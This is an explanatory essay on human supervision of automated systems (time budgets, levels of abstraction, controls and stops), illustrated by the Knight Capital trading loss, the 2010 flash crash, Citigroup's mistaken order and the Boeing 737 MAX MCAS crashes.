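# Why the human in the loop is often barely involved: supervising automated decisions across time scales and levels of abstraction

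## What a human supervisor must do, and in how much time

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its limits, watches it, or approves what it does. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail, deep-sea robotics and the monitoring of hospital patients. People now also supervise trading software, lending tools, targeting systems and AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages). Companies and public bodies often name the supervisor as the reason such a system is safe to run. How much the supervisor contributes to safety depends on what they can see while the system is running, how long they have to respond, and what they can do.

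Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who co-wrote that 1983 chapter, called the job supervisory control and divided it into functions. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors what happens, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result. In between, the computer runs its own control loop, in which it takes a measurement, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. This is the loop in the phrase "human in the loop". Planning, instructing and learning can take days if necessary, but monitoring and intervening happen while the machine runs, at the machine's pace. Sheridan and his co-authors pointed out that doing these two well requires absorbing a great deal of information quickly.

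More than forty years later, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, still define the oversight of AI in terms of monitoring and intervening. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is handover, where the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the person must spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is what they call synergy, where the person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that person and AI together do better than either would alone. They also warn of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

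### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must approve or contribute to each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. A human over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results afterwards, without following individual actions.

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test of whether the system would produce its output without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system produces an output by default, and the person can only prevent or change it from outside, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

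One payment system might hold every transfer until a clerk presses "approve", while another sends every transfer after sixty seconds unless the clerk objects. If the clerk falls asleep, the first system stops sending transfers, while the second sends them all unchecked. Baum and Laux are right to treat this as a difference in kind, although the two systems may look nearly the same on the clerk's screen and the best-known scale of levels of automation places them at adjacent levels, 5 and 6.

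Baum and Laux also divide the corrective role by time. A person can intervene while the system operates, read its logs every day or every week and adjust it, or set constraints before it starts. They class all three as being on the loop, though the last two are the work of the human over the loop as defined above. Unlike someone who intervenes live, a person who reads yesterday's log can change only later decisions, and a person who sets a limit shapes a whole class of decisions without intervening in any one of them. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance could remain workable for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to watch, but they do not develop the idea in that paper.

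Having a causal role also doesn't guarantee that the person performs it well. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop even if they never read one. Routinely approving outputs without judging them is called rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux argue that a prepared person with a working switch can protect people better than someone who rubber-stamps every case. They derive this possibility from their definitions, without running an experiment, so their argument doesn't show how often it occurs.

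### Time and load

The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. Researchers on automated driving use the same term for the seconds a driver has to regain control. A supervisor who is meant to step in can do so usefully only if

notice + understand + decide + act + effect < time budget

where each word stands for the time that the step takes. "Effect" is easy to forget. It covers everything between the command and its result, such as the closing of a valve or the braking distance of a train.

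In a hypothetical case, a tank begins to fill too fast and will overflow 90 seconds after the first odd reading. The alarm sounds after 20 seconds. The operator needs 40 seconds to find out which valve has stuck, 10 to choose a remedy and 5 to enter the command, and the backup valve takes 30 seconds to close. That makes 105 seconds, so the tank overflows. Even if the operator chose a remedy instantly, the total would be 95 seconds, which is still too late. A backup valve that closed in 10 seconds would bring the total down to 85 with the operator working no faster, so whether a person can supervise a machine depends in good part on the machine.

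Designers are most likely to underestimate the time a supervisor needs to understand the situation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reported that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and partly formed decisions that no single instrument reading could have given them. An operator who must act quickly without this preparation acts on minimal information.

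The time condition concerns one decision. A second condition concerns the flow of them:

reviewers needed = decisions per hour × time per review

If a system makes 1,200 decisions an hour and a proper review takes two minutes, it needs 40 reviewers, and somewhat more in practice because people take breaks and cases arrive unevenly. If the organisation employs four, they have 12 seconds per decision, which is enough time to read a name and a score and press a button.

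If the four reviewers insist on two minutes per case, they will get through 120 cases an hour and leave another 1,080 unreviewed. If they act as a gate, those cases wait for approval. More than 8,000 will have piled up by the end of an eight-hour shift, and somebody will soon ask the reviewers to hurry. If they act as a switch, the unreviewed cases take effect without anyone seeing them. The organisation could instead have the four examine one decision in ten carefully and use what they find to correct the system. This is work over the loop, and it may well be the best use of four people, but it does nothing for a person whose case was among the other nine.

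A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A loan application can usually wait a day without harm, so the time budget is long, but the supervisor's load may leave only 12 seconds to review it. Someone supervising a single machine has hardly any load, but will still be too late if the machine goes wrong in a fraction of a second.

### Levels of abstraction

This arithmetic holds only if the supervisor is looking at the right thing. The level of abstraction is the level of detail at which a person sees or controls a decision: a single action, a case, a plan, or a policy that covers many cases.

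Driving is the clearest example. *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations* (Schaap, 2012) describes a model that the psychologist John Michon proposed in 1971 and extended in 1985. At the strategic level, the driver chooses the destination, route and arrival time. At the tactical level, the driver deals with the road and other road users by overtaking, turning or keeping a distance. At the operational level, the driver steers and uses the pedals. The same levels appear in the debate on meaningful human control, which is the demand that a system respond to human reasons and that its results be traceable to people who understand their role. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) gives going home, overtaking and steering as examples of a driver's reasons.

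Each level has its own time scale. A strategic choice holds for the whole trip, which may last minutes or hours, while a tactical manoeuvre takes seconds. At the lowest level, a driver who is parking judges the situation and corrects the steering in a cycle that Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, puts at 100 to 500 milliseconds. Other models of driving divide the levels differently, but their levels also differ in time scale. Tanida and Pöppel describe nested windows of anticipation, the widest reaching from the start of the drive to its goal and a much narrower one covering a few seconds. Bellet, Bailly and colleagues (2007) describe a division from 1970 into three levels of performance, which also differ in time scale.

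In ordinary driving, higher-level decisions determine lower-level ones. The route determines the turn, and the turn determines the angle of the wheel. Michon later allowed for influence in the other direction. In Schaap's example, a car drifts off its line on a slippery road and the driver has to correct it at once, whatever the planned route. Some researchers doubt that the direction of influence switches and think drivers revise their goals all the time. On either view, the problem starts at the lowest and fastest level.

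Supervising an automated car is awkward because automation has taken over the lower levels of the driving task. According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the user determines the strategic task while the system handles the tactical and operational ones. This leaves the user with the level where decisions are made most slowly. Someone who knows the city and chooses a good route may still be unable to help when the wheel turns the wrong way half a second before an impact.

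Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver has a different role in each of three functions. The driver is in the loop only for lane changes, which the car does not make without the driver's confirmation. For routing, the driver is on the loop, because the car picks routes around traffic by itself but lets the driver override them. For emergency braking, the driver is over the loop, because the car brakes faster than anyone could intervene and the driver can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

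Supervisors can also miss problems because they see only individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor the system's performance over many tasks and retrain it if necessary. Unfair treatment of a group shows up only in aggregate, over days or weeks. A loan reviewer might read thirty refusals in a morning and find each one defensible, without being able to tell that the system refuses applicants from one district twice as often as others. More time per case would not help this reviewer, because finding the disparity requires comparing refusal rates across districts.

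### Controls, and when a stop helps

A supervisor who notices a problem in time, and at the right level, still needs a way to act on it. Herrmann uses "intervenability" for a design that lets people temporarily change the course of an automated process without shutting it down or permanently reprogramming it. His examples, from cars, route planners and warehouse software, can be ordered from the mildest control to the strongest.

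| Control | What the supervisor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks for the state of the system or the reason for an action | Finding out whether a dirty camera explains why a parking system has missed an obstacle |
| Limit | Narrows what the system may do | Reducing the speed on one stretch of road |
| Correct | Changes a single output | Altering the quantity on one warehouse order |
| Redirect | Gives the system another way to its goal | Making a route planner avoid a certain road |
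| Pause | Suspends the process and lets it resume | Halting automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| Take over | Does the task by hand for a time | Steering past a construction site |
| Stop | Ends the process, which then needs a restart | Pressing an emergency stop |

Every row above the last is a control short of stopping. Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they take, and his order is quite different. A pause takes the least effort, because the user only has to decide when to resume. Changing a threshold or a rule is harder, since the user must foresee what the change will do, and adjusting several processes that affect one another is hardest. A drastic control can therefore be easier to use than a mild one, which may be why a supervisor in a hurry chooses it. Herrmann derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and says that he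 has not tested it.

His argument against relying on the emergency stop is more practical. A stop can be costly and the restart slow, so people let a doubtful process run on or find a way around the stop. For example, some lorry drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger unwanted braking, and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time and then restores it with a signal.

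Stopping a system helps only if it has a safe state, a condition in which someone can halt it without the halt causing harm. A car that is parking itself has a safe state because it can stand still, but an aircraft in the air has none until it lands. Pausing a system also requires a safe state, since a pause is a temporary stop.

Bainbridge argued that a system should shut itself down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Where the process needs stabilising instead, the right response depends on how quickly the failure unfolds. People can manage the shutdown by hand if the process can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. With less time than that, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think. Failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, as in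 some nuclear reactors, require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the process.

### The ironies of automation

These rules come from a five-page article that has shaped most later thinking about supervised machines. In it, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and drew some examples from the flight deck. She began with the designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer's own errors then become a major source of trouble, and operators are still needed for the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

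Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct, so the process swings around its target. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a novice, yet has to take over when it is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

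Laboratory studies of vigilance dating back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happens there. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault has grown beyond control.

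She thought another difficulty was more serious. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, and then asks a person to check that it decides correctly. No one can do that in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how far to trust that assessment.

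Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. If people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. Managers will find this hardest to accept, because they have to pay for the training when nothing is going wrong.

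The article's argument relies on other people's studies. It explains why supervision tends to fail but doesn't measure how often. Some of its points also don't apply to every supervisor. The half-hour limit, for example, applies to someone watching a display on which little happens, whereas a reviewer with 300 cases an hour has too much to do.

People who only monitor automation lose awareness and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In the short term they lose track of what the system is doing, and in the long term they lose the ability to do the job by hand. These losses stay hidden while the automation works and show up when people must take over.

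Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. It can occur without fatigue or loss of skill, even in an alert expert on the first case of the day.

Long use may also create a subtler dependence. Baum and Laux imagine a hospital doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and has worked with it for so long that they now rank danger the way it does. The doctor can still override an alert, but is a weaker check on the system because it helped to form their judgement. For people who both work with a system and oversee it, Baum and Laux propose a separate overseer at another level of the organisation, and displays that show where the person's judgement differs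 from an independent benchmark.

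## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes to stop a trading system

Trading firms expect their staff to catch the mistakes of software that works far faster than anyone can follow. Knight Capital, a brokerage based in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

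### An update that reached seven servers out of eight

The system was a router called SMARS. It split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. A router of this kind has to count the shares already traded, so that it stops sending child orders once a customer who wants 1,000 shares has received 1,000.

SMARS still contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the routine's counter to an earlier point in the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, so if activated, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the routine.

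In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code, meant to replace Power Peg, reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July technicians installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

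The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when early orders passed through SMARS. An internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

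Once the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending out child orders. Another part of Knight's platform recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS. From 212 customer orders, the old routine produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

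### What Knight's staff could see and do

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate of that morning, unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to any control that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so staff had to know the figure. The screen also gave no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

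The staff also saw information at the wrong level of abstraction. A position is the sum of many trades, and the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell which system had produced them. The emails named the faulty routine, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem, even after the market opened.

Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the cause, and the team worked on the system while it continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because flagged orders kept arriving and those seven servers now passed them to Power Peg too. Undoing the update was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started the day it went live.

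Taking the eighth server out of service would have been enough at first, since the other seven worked properly, but the team had to know which server was at fault. Disconnecting the whole router required no diagnosis. It would have left customers' orders unfilled and Knight holding whatever it had already bought, but the positions would have stopped growing. Each further minute of searching added almost $150 million to them on average. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, which stopped when they passed a set limit on profit and loss.

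Speed explains only part of the loss. Knight had about 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, which was ample time to compare the software on eight servers. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident, as could a procedure that made the emails part of Knight's monitoring. Speed became decisive only when the market opened at 9:30, after which the staff could limit the harm but not prevent it altogether.

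Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The five-second pause of 2010

Two years before Knight's loss, an automatic control had interrupted a much larger disturbance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. It began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An investment firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless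 of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began to sell too. Their trading increased the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report on the crash by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, describes a pause in E-Mini trading in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28 p.m., the Stop Logic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, suspended trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of falling prices. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers showed more interest. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised.

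A pause like this is automatic because people are too slow to notice the fall, decide what to do and enter a command before the next thousand trades. Five seconds may be long enough for traders and their programs to place orders to buy, but it is far too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. A longer halt gives people time to investigate while trading is stopped. Since 2013, all US stock trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, except late in the day.

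It is less certain how much of the recovery the pause caused. The report establishes the order of events to the second, and slides that the CFTC and SEC (2010) staffs prepared for a joint meeting that May also date the start of the rebound to Stop Logic. But there is no similar crash without a pause to compare this one with, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* records that the original seller's algorithm kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, so the pause did not work by removing that seller. The findings are also the staffs' own, and the two commissions expressed no view on them.

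The pause did not protect the rest of the market either. A second collapse, in individual shares, began at around 2:45. One security traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-Mini had resumed trading, according to IFM (2011). Nasdaq, one of the main US stock exchanges, later cancelled all trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

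Knight could have built a similar control into its own router. The SEC noted that the firm had nothing that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. An automatic check able to suspend the router could have done so within seconds of the market opening. The technology team might still have needed 45 minutes to find the missed server, but Knight would have lost far less money while they searched.

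### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million in the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened to the order almost minute by minute.

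The trader did check the size of the order. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price, but a data feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field read −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked to continue. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest reported soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling through the list. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

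After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader had indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss a warning they see often, usually for no good reason. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders in the region had good reason to override soft blocks.

The trader could not override the hard blocks, which applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. Other automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion after trading had begun. The soft blocks, which made up most of the list, stopped no orders. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion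 by the time of the incident, but the London desk had none.

Hard limits depend on the numbers people choose for them. Citigroup later cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. On a different Citigroup system, traders changed a maximum size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, they didn't know they needed.

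A person nevertheless ended the incident. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk display and saw a large and rapidly growing short position where there should have been a long one. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled what was left at 9:10:30. The teams responsible for monitoring such orders played no part in stopping it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts within six seconds but escalated none of them. That desk was calling other trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

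By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The loss was small for an order of this size, largely because the trading algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so a person could find the mistake after 11 minutes and still prevent most of the damage.

A Citigroup failure in May 2021 was more like Knight's. An algorithm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, but Citigroup's monitoring staff had not, because a software bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders and its alert. An IT team asked the responsible desk for approval and cancelled the parent order, which ended all its child orders without shutting down the whole system. Even so, they didn't finish until 14:45, after the algorithm had generated more than a million orders.

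### What the rules require, and what they leave to people

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

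The European Union lists the controls in more detail, and the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains them. The briefing comes from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision in the EU. It is not binding, but it interprets rules that are. The first four controls in the table are limits that a firm must apply before an order reaches the market. The firm is also responsible for the kill function, while the exchange is responsible for trading halts.

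| Control | What it does | In the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders at prices outside a set range | Knight had one, but it did not cover the 212 orders |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks orders above a set size | Stopped $248 billion of Citigroup's order |
| Maximum message limit | Caps the messages a firm sends to a venue | Citigroup's system suspended orders when they came too fast |
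| Execution throttle | Limits how often a strategy can repeat itself | Could have caught Power Peg |
| Kill function | Cancels a firm's unexecuted orders at once | Would have left Knight with the trades already made |
| Trading halt | Suspends trading for everyone | Paused the E-Mini for five seconds |

Several points in the briefing address the failures at Knight and Citigroup. Firms must have hard blocks that traders cannot override on their own. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, but suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order. It expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders, so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot exceed the original order. Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time. An IT department does not count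 as independent because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading apply whenever an algorithm has set the price, timing or size of an order, even if a trader authorises each order before it goes out.

People still have to choose the limits, keep them up to date, decide when to use the kill function and work out when it is safe to reconnect. Choosing and reviewing limits is work over the loop, which they can do without time pressure. They have to decide whether to use the kill function under pressure, so ESMA wants firms to write down in advance what happens when a control is triggered.

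There is little evidence on how well the controls work. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed the limits that firms apply before trading, following the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms used such limits, but that practices differed and were not always robust. The review did not show how much harm the limits prevent. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each control is triggered. Those counts will help only if someone also examines the orders behind them, since a blocked order may have been a mistake or a sensible trade.

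ESMA also asks firms to take AI into account when they set their limits, because some now use it to generate trading signals for their algorithms. Small recalibrations of such a model can add up to a large, untested change in its behaviour. Firms don't need to understand the model to cap the value of an order, and the cap blocks an oversized order whether it results from a neural network or a number in the wrong field.

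## Boeing 737 MAX: a switch that turned off too much

Knight's staff could have disconnected their router and looked for the fault with trading stopped, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so pilots must deal with a faulty system while they keep flying. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crews lost control after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

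The pilots were on the loop, with switches that stopped MCAS. The Ethiopian crew used them 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, but the switches also disconnected the electric motor that the crew needed to undo what MCAS had done.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tipped the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both inquiries. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it.

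MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. They also trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser itself so that the aircraft holds its pitch without anyone pulling or pushing the column. When the stabiliser is far out of position, pilots have to pull hard on the column just to stay level, and in the worst case the elevator cannot counteract the stabiliser.

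MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle is too large. The 737 MAX had a sensor for it on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for nine or ten seconds on the flights that crashed. Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again.

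Boeing's original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly close to a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds. MCAS could also repeat the movement, so the total could exceed 2.5 degrees.

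Boeing had already built a more cautious version for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had little power to push the nose down. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick, as they do anyway when the nose drops.

### The four-second assumption

To certify an aircraft with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, a manufacturer has to rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. More serious ratings require stronger precautions. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or add to their work. This rating did not require a second sensor.

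The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, in effect as a substitute for a second sensor. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the movement of the stabiliser, counter it with the column without unusual skill or strength, and re-trim immediately. If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a memorised procedure. In that procedure, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set two cut-out switches and trim by hand. In its guidance, the FAA presumed that pilots would do all this within four seconds, and the House committee found that Boeing applied the same figure to MCAS.

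The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a fault. Boeing had some data from a simulator session in 2012. One of its pilots reacted to a stabiliser runaway in about four seconds, helped by what an engineer called "teamwork". The other took more than ten seconds to use the cut-out switch and found the condition "catastrophic", because by then he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

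Those few seconds matter because the stabiliser keeps moving. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved it by 2.5 units in nine seconds. At that rate, it has moved a little over one unit if the pilot responds after four seconds, and the full 2.5 units if the pilot takes ten.

The simulator session should have made Boeing doubt a rating that relied on pilots responding within four seconds. It involved two people and tested the fault in a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn that airline pilots rarely have reason to fly, so it doesn't show how the average airline pilot would have responded. Afterwards, the engineer asked colleagues whether they should treat the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone had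 passed it on to the FAA, which had no specific rule requiring Boeing to do so.

Boeing's hazard tests also did not simulate the broken sensor that might cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. In the simulator, its engineers just moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop, but got none of the other warnings that a broken sensor produces, which would make the fault hard to recognise.

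In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, another engineer wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants in a review meeting that month, before certification, decided against a redesign. Boeing's engineers and pilots judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. After the Lion Air crash, investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator and found that two made the column too heavy to move if the pilot did nothing to counter them.

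### Many alerts and no name for the fault

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's column began to shake, a stall warning. Airspeed and altitude readings on the left disagreed with those on the right, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. One bad sensor caused all of this, but each alert indicated only one consequence of the fault, and none indicated that a system was moving the stabiliser because of a false reading.

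The Ethiopian crew received an even more confusing set of warnings. The left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees within a second of failing, while the right one never showed more than 15.3. A caution light then directed the pilots to the anti-ice system. Later, a ground-proximity warning sounded and "PULL UP" appeared on both main displays. The shaking column continued to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall, which usually means it is flying too slowly, while a separate alarm correctly warned that it was flying too fast.

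About four minutes after the sensor failed, the Ethiopian captain asked what the caution light had been for. The pilots called up the stored faults, and he read out "Left Alpha Vane", the name of the faulty sensor. The crew had found the broken part less than a minute before the recordings ended, but they could not tell from its name that MCAS relied on it.

Pilots faced a problem of abstraction as well as of load. They had information about instruments and forces, but had to make a decision about a hidden chain of cause and effect, from a sensor through MCAS to the stabiliser. They could do that only if they knew the chain existed, and the Lion Air pilots did not, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission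 to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

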